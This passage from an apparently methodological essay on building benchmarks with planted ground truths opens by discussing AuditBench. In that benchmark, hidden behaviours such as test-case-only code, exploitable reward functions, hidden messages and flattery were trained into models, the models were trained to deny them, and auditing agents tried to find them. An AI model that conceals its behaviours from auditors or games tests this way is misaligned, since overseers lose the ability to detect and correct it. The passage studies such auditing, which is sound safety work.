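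The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 texts about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The researchers then trained each model further, with either SFT or KTO, to make it less likely to admit to the behaviour.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one additional tool. Each run ended with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Wrong guesses were not penalised, so the score does not measure how often an auditor would report faults that a model does not have.

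With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a helper model to write the openings of many different texts, which the audited model then continued outside the chat format. Nearly all of the tool's advantage came from the document-trained models, where the agent succeeded in about 85 per cent of runs. The overall average implies a success rate of about 31 per cent on the transcript-trained models.

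The tool closely matches the way the behaviour was planted, because it gets the model to write documents and the model was trained on documents that state the answer. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* gives evidence that such models can reproduce their training documents. The research group collected 18,584 completions from smaller, document-trained AuditBench models based on Qwen, without telling the models that they were PRISM-4. Of these completions, 15.2 per cent mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 that did, 41 per cent had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those described the hidden behaviour as an established fact.

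The AuditBench team pointed out in a reply that its main results come from the Llama models, not from Qwen. Arcadia Alignment did not measure the leak in Llama, but text completion succeeds there too, which suggests a similar leak. A model that developed a behaviour naturally would probably have no reports about it to repeat.

The value of white-box tools, which look inside the model or alter its activations, also depended on how the model was trained. The table shows how much these five tools changed the agent's success rate on average, compared with chat alone.

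| How the behaviour was planted | Further training | Average change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | SFT | less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

A benchmark made only of the models in the first row would have led researchers to recommend white-box tools. On the models in the last row, 9 of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. These results justify Sheshadri and colleagues' advice to test auditing tools on models trained in many different ways.

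These results are weaker evidence about why document-trained models are easier to audit. Half of the training transcripts were ordinary conversations, a 1:1 mixture, but the description of document training mentions no unrelated texts. Szablewski and colleagues point out that AuditBench also did not match its models for how strongly they show their behaviours. Either of these differences could affect which tools work.

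A low score may also be due to the agent. In two thirds of the runs that offered a simpler text-completion tool, the agent never used it. Steering models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

### How many of the planted behaviours show

Before using AuditBench models in their own tests, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked whether the models did what their descriptions said. They screened 13 of the Qwen versions, all with transcript and KTO training, against two preregistered criteria, meaning criteria fixed in advance:

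1. The model had to show its behaviour in more than 50 per cent of responses to prompts designed to trigger it.
2. It had to do so clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen model. The lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference had to exceed 20 percentage points.

Three invented models, each tested on 100 prompts along with the original, show how the criteria work.

| Rate in the organism | Rate in the original model | Lower end of the interval for the difference | Result |
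|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 39 points | Passes |
| 60% | 30% | 17 points | Fails the second criterion |
| 45% | 0% | 35 points | Fails the first criterion |

Seven of the 13 real models passed. Their behaviours were opposing AI regulation, protecting animals, flattering Anthropic researchers' work, inventing citations, encouraging emotional attachment, defending objects, and writing code that only handles the given test cases. The six that failed were meant to hide messages in synthetic data, defer to mistaken users, flatter, write reward functions that an AI could exploit, favour Russian interests, and promote themselves.

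The planting may still have had an effect on a model that fails. The third invented model clearly has its behaviour, and in the second the planting probably doubled an existing tendency. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the Qwen versions display their behaviours. That is compatible with the failures here, because that study used different scenarios and a different judge and did not require a 50 per cent rate.

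Some of the six may also have failed because the screening tested for slightly different behaviours from the ones AuditBench planted. AuditBench describes the preference for Russia as subtle, but the screening gave no credit to a balanced answer with a neutral conclusion. It describes the flattery as sensible and appropriate, while the screening tested for unwarranted praise in place of honest criticism. The judge also scored one response at a time, which may miss behaviours that develop over a conversation. In the Llama tests, an agent given summaries of longer automated conversations identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone.

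The failures also aren't direct evidence about the Llama models behind AuditBench's main results, or about the document-trained Qwen versions. They matter to anyone who tests an auditing tool on these six Qwen models, because when a tool finds nothing, it may have missed the behaviour, or the model may rarely show it. Using only the other seven removes most of that doubt, but it also removes many of the subtler behaviours, which an auditor is most likely to miss.

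## Designing and checking ground truths that expose failures

Benchmark makers could have caught many of the faults in the earlier examples before publishing. It takes a few lines of code to sort variables by their variance, and a few hundred prompts to check whether a model shows its planted behaviour. The seven steps below follow the order in which a careful team would build a benchmark, from choosing the generators to deciding who runs the test.

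### 1. Cross the methods with the generators

Benchmark designers should first list what each method assumes. They can then choose generators so that every method is tested on some data that satisfy its assumptions and some that break them. The first kind of test shows whether the method and its software work at all, and the second shows what will happen to users whose data break the assumptions. If one method is tested only on data that satisfy its assumptions, and its rival only on data that break its own, the gap between their scores may come entirely from the choice of generator.

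Methods for finding causes in time series are a convenient example, because Butler and colleagues list the main assumptions of nine of them. The table below covers two of those assumptions and four of the methods. PCMCI keeps a link between two series only if they remain related after it accounts for the other suspected causes. LPCMCI extends PCMCI to systems with unrecorded causes.

| Generator | Granger causality | PCMCI | LPCMCI | Convergent cross mapping |
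|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dynamics, all causes recorded | Friendly | Friendly | Friendly | Hostile |
| Random dynamics, a common cause hidden | Hostile | Hostile | Friendly | Hostile |
| No randomness, all causes recorded | Hostile | Hostile | Hostile | Friendly |
| No randomness, a common cause hidden | Hostile | Hostile | Hostile | Friendly in theory |

A benchmark that used only random systems with every cause recorded would favor three of these methods and handicap convergent cross mapping. The entry reads "friendly in theory" because the theory behind cross mapping does not formally rule out hidden causes, but Butler and colleagues warn that a strong one can still produce false links. A crossed test would show how much this problem matters.

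Methods usually depend on more than their published assumptions. NOTEARS, for example, turned out to depend on the units of the data, which have no bearing on what causes what. Benchmark makers can test for such dependencies by changing something that doesn't affect the planted answer, such as the units, the order of the columns or the names in a prompt. If a method's score changes, the method is using something other than the planted structure.

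Research teams can also test their methods on generators built by rival teams. In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) studied two pairs of new methods, one for finding genes whose activity differs between two conditions and one for sorting cancer patients into subtypes. They tested each method on the data, competing methods and scoring rules chosen by the developers of the other method in its pair. Three of the four methods did worse in this test than in their own developers' evaluation.

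The two gene methods, SFMEB and MBCdeg, each came with simulated data from its developers. SFMEB ranked first in 13 of its own 15 settings but did worse than every rival in 17 of MBCdeg's 24. MBCdeg did worse than every rival in 10 of SFMEB's 15 settings. Swapping the data caused most of the change in rank, and swapping the rival methods made little difference.

The cause was less obvious for the cancer methods, which came with real data. PINSPlus found patient groups with significantly different survival in 25 of its developers' 34 datasets, far more than its rivals did. On the other team's ten datasets, it was among the three worst methods by this measure. The original 34 datasets had covered all ten of these cancers, and PINSPlus had succeeded on nine of them. Nießl and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from differences in how the two teams prepared the data. A crossed design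 can therefore reveal that a method's performance depends on a choice nobody had considered part of the test.

Four methods with one new design each are too few to show how often this happens. Nießl and colleagues also kept the parameter settings from the original papers, which may not have suited the new data.

### 2. Break one assumption by degrees

A hostile generator can show that a method fails, but not how far the data must depart from the method's assumptions before it does. Benchmark designers can measure this by varying one assumption in small steps, holding everything else fixed, and reporting where the ranking changes. Each step gives a misspecified ground truth, which is a planted answer whose generator deliberately violates one of the method's assumptions.

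*John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003) describes an early example, which the statistician John Tukey published in 1960. Most of the noise comes from a normal distribution with variance 1, but a share e of it comes from one three times as spread out, with variance 9. Tukey varied e from 0 to one half.

We can extend the earlier comparison of the mean and the median using the same noise. The noise variance is (1 − e) + 9e, or 1 + 8e, so the error variance of the mean is (1 + 8e)/n, where n is the number of points. The noise density at its centre is 0.399 × (1 − 2e/3), so the large-sample formula gives an error variance of 1.571/[n(1 − 2e/3)²] for the median.

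| Share of wide points, e | Error variance of the mean, times n | Error variance of the median, times n |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.57 |
| 5% | 1.40 | 1.68 |
| 10% | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 20% | 2.60 | 2.09 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 3.53 |

The ranking changes just above 10 per cent. The mean would win easily on a benchmark with purely normal noise and lose on one with 20 per cent of wide points. Both results are correct, but to know when to switch, a user needs the crossing point and an estimate of e in their own data.

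Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, gathered such estimates from engineering, medicine and earthquake records. The reported share of wrong values ranged from less than 1 per cent to 20 per cent, and Hampel considered 5 to 10 per cent typical. If the wrong values are about as wild as Tukey's, many real datasets lie just below the crossing point, where the choice between the mean and the median matters little.

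A sweep can also show that neither of the methods being compared is the best choice. As e rises from 0 to 10 per cent, the mean's efficiency falls from 100 to about 70 per cent of the best possible. According to Hampel, a mean that leaves out the highest and lowest 6 per cent of the points stays above about 95 per cent over the whole range. This trimmed mean is a good choice when e is unknown, although the ordinary mean is slightly better when the noise is exactly normal.

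A tiny departure from an assumption can change a ranking. With purely normal noise, the standard deviation is a better measure of spread than the average absolute deviation, which is only 88 per cent as efficient. The average absolute deviation becomes the more efficient of the two once 0.18 per cent of the points, or about 2 in 1,000, come from a wider distribution. Tukey's paper gave the figure as 1.8 per cent, and Peter Huber later corrected it. A sweep in steps of 5 per cent would show only that the ranking changes somewhere between 0 and 5 per cent.

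Tests on neural networks may need to vary how strongly the planted behaviour was trained into the model, since changing that alone took one backdoor detector from perfect detection to none. Testers need to remove known by-products before the sweep begins. Otherwise a method may look robust because each violation leaves intact the by-product it relies on, as measurement error left the order of the variances intact.

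### 3. Use a generator that belongs to none of the methods

If the generator uses the same formula as one of the methods, that method may have an advantage at every step of the sweep. A plasmode design can reduce this problem by starting from real data, keeping most of their structure and adding an effect of known size.

*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test audits of bias in language models. In these audits, a model rates invented people on traits such as anxiety. The auditors look for interactions, which are combinations of identities whose ratings differ from what the separate identities would predict. The usual rule flags a combination if its ratings are further from a reference point than the ratings for either identity alone.

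This rule can flag a combination in which nothing interacts. Suppose a model gives women 3 extra points for anxiety and Muslims 4 extra points for depression. If the two effects add up, its ratings for a Muslim woman are √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference, which is more than either effect alone. Rahul and colleagues' own method, ADDIS, instead measures the distance from the sum of the separate effects, and that distance is zero here.

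To compare the methods, they collected real answers from language models about 10,000 invented Indian people, each with six identity attributes. They then rebuilt every answer:

new answer = overall average + the average effect of each of the six attributes + leftover × (+1 or −1 at random)

The leftover is the part of the original answer that the averages do not explain. The new data keep the ordinary effects of each attribute and the real size of the leftovers, but the random signs cancel out any original interaction on average. The researchers then planted interactions by shifting the answers of everyone in a few chosen combinations of attributes by a known amount.

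This generator is a less independent check on ADDIS than Rahul and colleagues suggest. They call it impartial because it never fits the regression that ADDIS uses. But they assigned most of the attributes independently of one another, and in such data adding up group averages gives nearly the same prediction as the regression. ADDIS also judges significance by randomly flipping the signs of leftovers, as the generator does. The example with 3, 4 and 5 points shows the fault in the usual rule without any simulation, and the results are still good evidence against that rule. They are weaker evidence that ADDIS would do as well on data from an unrelated generator.

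A stricter test is to generate the data with a rival's software. MBCdeg's developers did this with the simulator from TCC, the method they saw as its main competitor, and included the kind of data that TCC's normalisation step was meant to handle. MBCdeg still generally beat TCC in the settings where TCC did well. A match between the simulator's assumptions and MBCdeg's is a less likely explanation for this result, since the simulator should have favoured TCC. However, one version of MBCdeg uses the same normalisation step, so the simulated data may have suited both methods.

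### 4. Search for the worst plausible generator

A sweep covers only the departures that the makers thought of, while a search may find others. Let G be a set of generators that the makers consider plausible. A method's worst-case score is then

min S(m, g), over all g in G

The generator that produces this minimum supplies an adversarial ground truth, a planted answer chosen within stated limits to make the method fail.

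Even a search over two options can change a ranking. Rahul and colleagues planted interactions of the same size either in the direction that the combination's ordinary effects already moved the ratings or at right angles to it. The table shows the share of these interactions each method found. The researchers had corrected the usual rule's significance test, so the two methods differ here only in what they measure.

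| Size of the interaction | Direction | Usual rule | ADDIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Same as the ordinary effects | 43% | 38% |
| 0.4 | At right angles | 0% | 53% |
| 0.8 | Same as the ordinary effects | 93% | 90% |
| 0.8 | At right angles | 35% | 97% |

A benchmark that planted every interaction in the same direction as the ordinary effects would have put the usual rule slightly ahead. But when each method is scored on the worse of its two directions, ADDIS leads by 38 to 0 per cent for the smaller interaction and by 90 to 35 per cent for the larger. An interaction at right angles to the ordinary effects is plausible, because the ratings have nine dimensions and most directions in such a space are close to perpendicular to any given one.

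If G has no limits, a bad worst case tells us nothing, because some generator defeats any method. Boulesteix and Eugster (2012), in *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*, similarly warn that a method with good results in many comparisons may still do badly on a particular dataset. If G has limits, the result depends on where the makers set them, as the mean and the median show. In the next table, G contains every mixture in which up to 10 per cent of the points are wide, and the rows differ in how wide those points may be.

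| Greatest spread allowed, compared with ordinary points | Worst case for the mean, times n | Worst case for the median, times n | Points more than 5 from the centre, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.80 | 1.80 | 10 |
| 5 times | 3.40 | 1.86 | 32 |
| 10 times | 10.90 | 1.90 | 62 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.94 | up to 100 |

Real data can help to set the limit. If only 10 of 1,000 real measurements are more than 5 units from the centre, we can rule out a mixture in which 10 per cent of the points are ten times as spread out as the rest, because it would put about 62 points that far out. A mixture with only 1.5 per cent of such points would produce about 9, which fits well. Under that mixture, the error variance is about 2.5 for the mean and 1.6 for the median, so the median is clearly better. But a mixture with 10 per cent of points at three times the spread fits equally well, and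 under it the two methods have about the same error variance.

Generators that match the real data on one statistic can still rank the methods differently. Matching the statistics that determine the scores helps more. The error of the mean depends only on the variance of the noise, so matching the real variance determines the mean's score, whatever else the generator does. The median's score depends on the height of the distribution at its centre. If nobody knows which statistics matter for a complicated method, one way to find out is to compare its scores on several generators that all match the real data.

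Matching cannot always settle the planted answer either. A causal chain and its reverse can produce exactly the same data, so if G contains both, every method has a poor worst case. A fairer search looks for the generator on which a method falls furthest behind the best available one:

max [S(best method for g, g) − S(m, g)], over all g in G

When a method fails, the gap between its performance and the best method's is large if another method could have found the answer. If the data do not determine the answer, the gap is small because the best method fails too.

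Testing at a few extremes takes less work than an open-ended search. In 1970 and 1971, Tukey and colleagues at Princeton compared 64 ways of estimating the centre of a distribution. Kafadar explains that this work led to three standard test cases, known as corners. The first is purely normal noise. The second is the same except that one point is drawn from a distribution ten times as wide. In a sample of 20, that point raises the error variance of the mean about sixfold. The third, called the slash, divides normal noise by a random number between 0 and 1, which produces so many extreme values that the variance is infinite. Tukey called it "as unrealistic as the Gaussian but in the opposite direction". An estimator that does well at all three corners will probably cope with the milder cases between them.

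Generators found by a search also need a second run on fresh data. If 100 generators were equally hard and random error moved each score by about 0.02, the lowest score would typically be 0.05 too low by chance.

### 5. Check that the planted answer is true of the object tested

A planted answer can describe the data correctly and still be wrong about a model trained on them. This often happens in tests of feature attribution methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. Suppose the rule that made the data is y = 2x₁, and a second input, x₂, always equals x₁. A model could then predict y perfectly by computing 2x₁, 2x₂ or x₁ + x₂. Training that favours small weights would produce x₁ + x₂, because its squared weights add up to 2 instead of 4. A method that correctly reported that this model uses both inputs equally would lose marks if the answer key listed only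 x₁.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the two kinds of truth and argue that an explanation should match the model, even when the model has learned the wrong rule. They build on an earlier test that used computer-drawn birds made of separate parts, such as wings and a beak. The importance of a part is the change in the model's output when the part is removed:

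importance of the wings = output for the whole bird − output for the bird without wings

Removing the wings from a photograph would mean inventing whatever was behind them, and the model might react to the invented background. A drawing program can leave the wings out. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend this approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series.

Measuring the answer on the model in this way keeps it true of that model, but the answer key again shares a procedure with some of the methods it tests. Many attribution methods also remove inputs and record the change, so the answer key favours them. Removing one feature at a time can also hide features the model uses. If a model recognises a species by its wings or its beak, and either is enough, removing just one changes nothing, so the answer key would give both an importance of zero.

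Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoid the mismatch between data and model by writing the model themselves. Each of their tests on tables of data pairs a synthetic dataset with a small handmade network that follows the intended rule exactly. Each pair isolates one kind of behaviour, much as programmers test one function at a time:

- **Conflicting features.** One input cancels the effect of another. A normal temperature is usually reassuring, for example, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever.
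- **Meaningful zeros.** A heart rate of 0 matters a great deal, but some methods may give an input no importance when its value is 0.
- **Interacting features.** The weight of one input depends on the category of another, such as salary counting differently for older and younger people in a credit score.

These tests exposed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements one of the methods. However, handmade networks may lack the complications of trained ones. The image tests in *XAI-Units* are less reliable because they assume that a well-trained network relies on the object in the foreground, when it may have learned to use the background.

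*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) combines both kinds of test. Oh wrote eight functions, seven with known interactions between inputs and one without any. In the first round, Oh applied the explanation methods to the functions themselves, and in the second, to models trained on noisy samples from them. The table gives each method's precision, the share of its top-ranked input pairs that really interact in the function, averaged over the seven functions with interactions. Localized CBFI is Oh's method, and k-SII is an established one.

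| Model being explained | Localized CBFI | k-SII |
|---|---|---|
| The true function | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Random forest | 0.891 | 0.944 |
| XGBoost | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Neural network | 0.856 | 0.948 |

When an explanation method is applied to the true function, any error must come from the method. Both methods are almost perfect there, so these functions reveal no basic fault in either. The lower scores on trained models combine the methods' errors with those of the models, which may have missed real interactions or added false ones. For example, neither method found interactions in the function that has none, but both found small ones in every model trained on it. Some of these may exist in the models, in which case the methods were right to report them.

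k-SII does better than localized CBFI on all three models. Both methods explained the same models, so the models' errors cannot explain the gap. Oh attributes it mainly to random sampling error in localized CBFI when several weak interactions are present. A benchmark that used only the true functions would have missed the gap.

Even a late step in generating the data can make a planted answer wrong. Rahul and colleagues found this when they rounded their synthetic ratings to whole numbers, as on a questionnaire. Suppose the usual rating is 3.0 and each of two identities adds 0.3. Either identity alone gives 3.3, which rounds to 3, but both together give 3.6, which rounds to 4. The rounded ratings contain an interaction that nobody planted. In an average dataset, rounding created a noticeable interaction in about 3 of the 738 combinations, so flagging one of those is not a false alarm.

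Models with planted behaviours need a similar check before anyone uses them to score an auditing tool, since only 7 of the 13 AuditBench models in one screening clearly showed their planted behaviour.

### 6. Include entrants and cases with known results

Three additions test the benchmark itself. The makers should know roughly how each of them will score before running anything.

| Addition | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
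|---|---|---|
| Oracle, which receives the planted answer | Top score | The metric or the answer key is faulty |
| Trivial baseline, which uses one simple clue | Low score | The planting left a by-product |
| Negative control, with nothing planted | Nothing found | The method raises false alarms, or the control contains something after all |

The oracle takes almost no work to run, and it showed that a metric for sparse autoencoders ranked a perfect entrant below 11 imperfect ones. A trivial baseline needs more thought, because its designer must guess which clue the planting might have left. Sorting variables by variance worked so well as a baseline on causal graphs because it isolated a single clue. Several baselines that each use a different clue are more informative than one that combines the clues.

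A negative control should lack only the planted structure and otherwise resemble the real data. In Rahul and colleagues' results, one version of the usual rule judges significance by comparing the real data with shuffled copies, in which each invented person receives someone else's identities. Shuffling removes interactions, but it also removes every ordinary effect of identity, so almost any dataset with ordinary effects looks exceptional by comparison. On datasets without interactions, this version raised an average of 66.1 false alarms among the 738 combinations.

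When the researchers replaced the shuffled copies with ones that kept the ordinary effects, the average fell to 0.03, slightly better than ADDIS's 0.09. But the corrected rule found only 32 per cent of planted interactions, compared with 84 per cent for ADDIS. A method that never flags anything would pass every negative control, so passing them means little without tests in which there is something to find.

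How well a method scores also depends on the kind of case planted. ADDIS combines all the answers about a person into one distance, which dilutes an interaction that affects only one question. ADDIS found 53 per cent of the planted interactions of this kind. A regression that tests each question separately found 97 per cent, but only about half of its flags were correct, compared with 98 per cent of ADDIS's.

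### 7. Separate the planting from the method, and fix the design in advance

Even honest researchers can bias a benchmark through a series of reasonable decisions. Pawel, Kook and Reeve demonstrated this in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies* (2022) with AINET, a prediction method they invented for the purpose. AINET modifies the elastic net, an established form of regression, in a way that sounds sensible but should not help on the data they planned to use.

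The researchers first published a plan with 128 simulated scenarios and followed it. AINET did about as well as the ordinary elastic net and showed no systematic advantage over logistic regression or random forest. It consistently beat only the adaptive elastic net, another variant of the elastic net. The researchers then made AINET look better in three steps.

1. They changed the generator so that only a few variables mattered and one had a curved effect. AINET now beat simple logistic regression in some conditions.
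2. They dropped the elastic net from the comparison, because AINET still barely improved on it. They could justify this by pointing out that the remaining rivals included a simpler method, a more flexible one and a similar one.
3. They reported only the conditions with little data for each variable, where AINET looked best. They could say that journals want short papers, or that AINET was always meant for such data.

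A reader who saw only the final comparison would have concluded that AINET was an improvement. No step involved false data, and each had a plausible excuse. Changing the generator until one method wins is the search from step 4 run in the opposite direction. Either search is useful for learning where a method works if the researchers report every condition they tried.

Pawel and colleagues recommend registering the design in advance, including the generators, rival methods, scores and number of repetitions. They admit that this is weaker protection for simulations than for clinical trials. A simulation takes so little effort that someone can rerun it until the result looks good and register the plan afterwards. Registration also doesn't stop researchers from planning a test that favours their own method.

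Dividing the work between two groups protects against more of these problems. If one group plants the answers and another analyses the data without knowing how they were planted, the analysts cannot tune their method to the generator. Pawel and colleagues cite a 2020 study that worked this way. An easier alternative is to hide the names of the methods until the analysis is finished. Pawel and colleagues also suggest working with people who know the rival methods well.

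Boulesteix and Eugster explain why such knowledge matters. Researchers whose own method gives a poor result tend to hunt for a programming error, but if a rival's method does badly, they are more likely to accept the result. Boulesteix and Eugster therefore call for neutral comparison studies, which they define by three conditions:

- The main purpose is the comparison, not the introduction of a new method.
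- The authors are reasonably neutral towards the methods.
- The authors choose the methods, data and scores in a rational way.

*Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) adds that a benchmark's authors should ideally have equal experience with every method.

Neutral studies can also correct for results that are never published. Boulesteix and Eugster imagine ten teams that have the same promising idea, which does not work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. The ninth sees an improvement by chance, and the tenth adjusts the method until it comes out ahead on the data at hand. The literature contains two successes and no failures. A large neutral comparison gives researchers a place to publish the failures.

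The experiment by Nießl and colleagues offers a little evidence that reusing the design of an earlier comparison helps. Of their four methods, only NEMO remained the best on the other team's design. Its developers had tested it by adding it to a benchmark they had already published and had intended to be neutral, so they had little room to adjust the test in its favour. But this is a single case, and NEMO may simply be a better method.

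Neutral comparisons also have limitations. Their authors may know some methods less well than the developers do, and Nießl and colleagues suspect that differences in expertise explain part of the drop from original to later results. Boulesteix and Eugster add that comparisons often use no more than 10 to 15 datasets, which is probably too few when the ranking varies so much from one dataset to the next. Even a neutral team would probably have ranked NOTEARS near the top on the usual simulated causal graphs.
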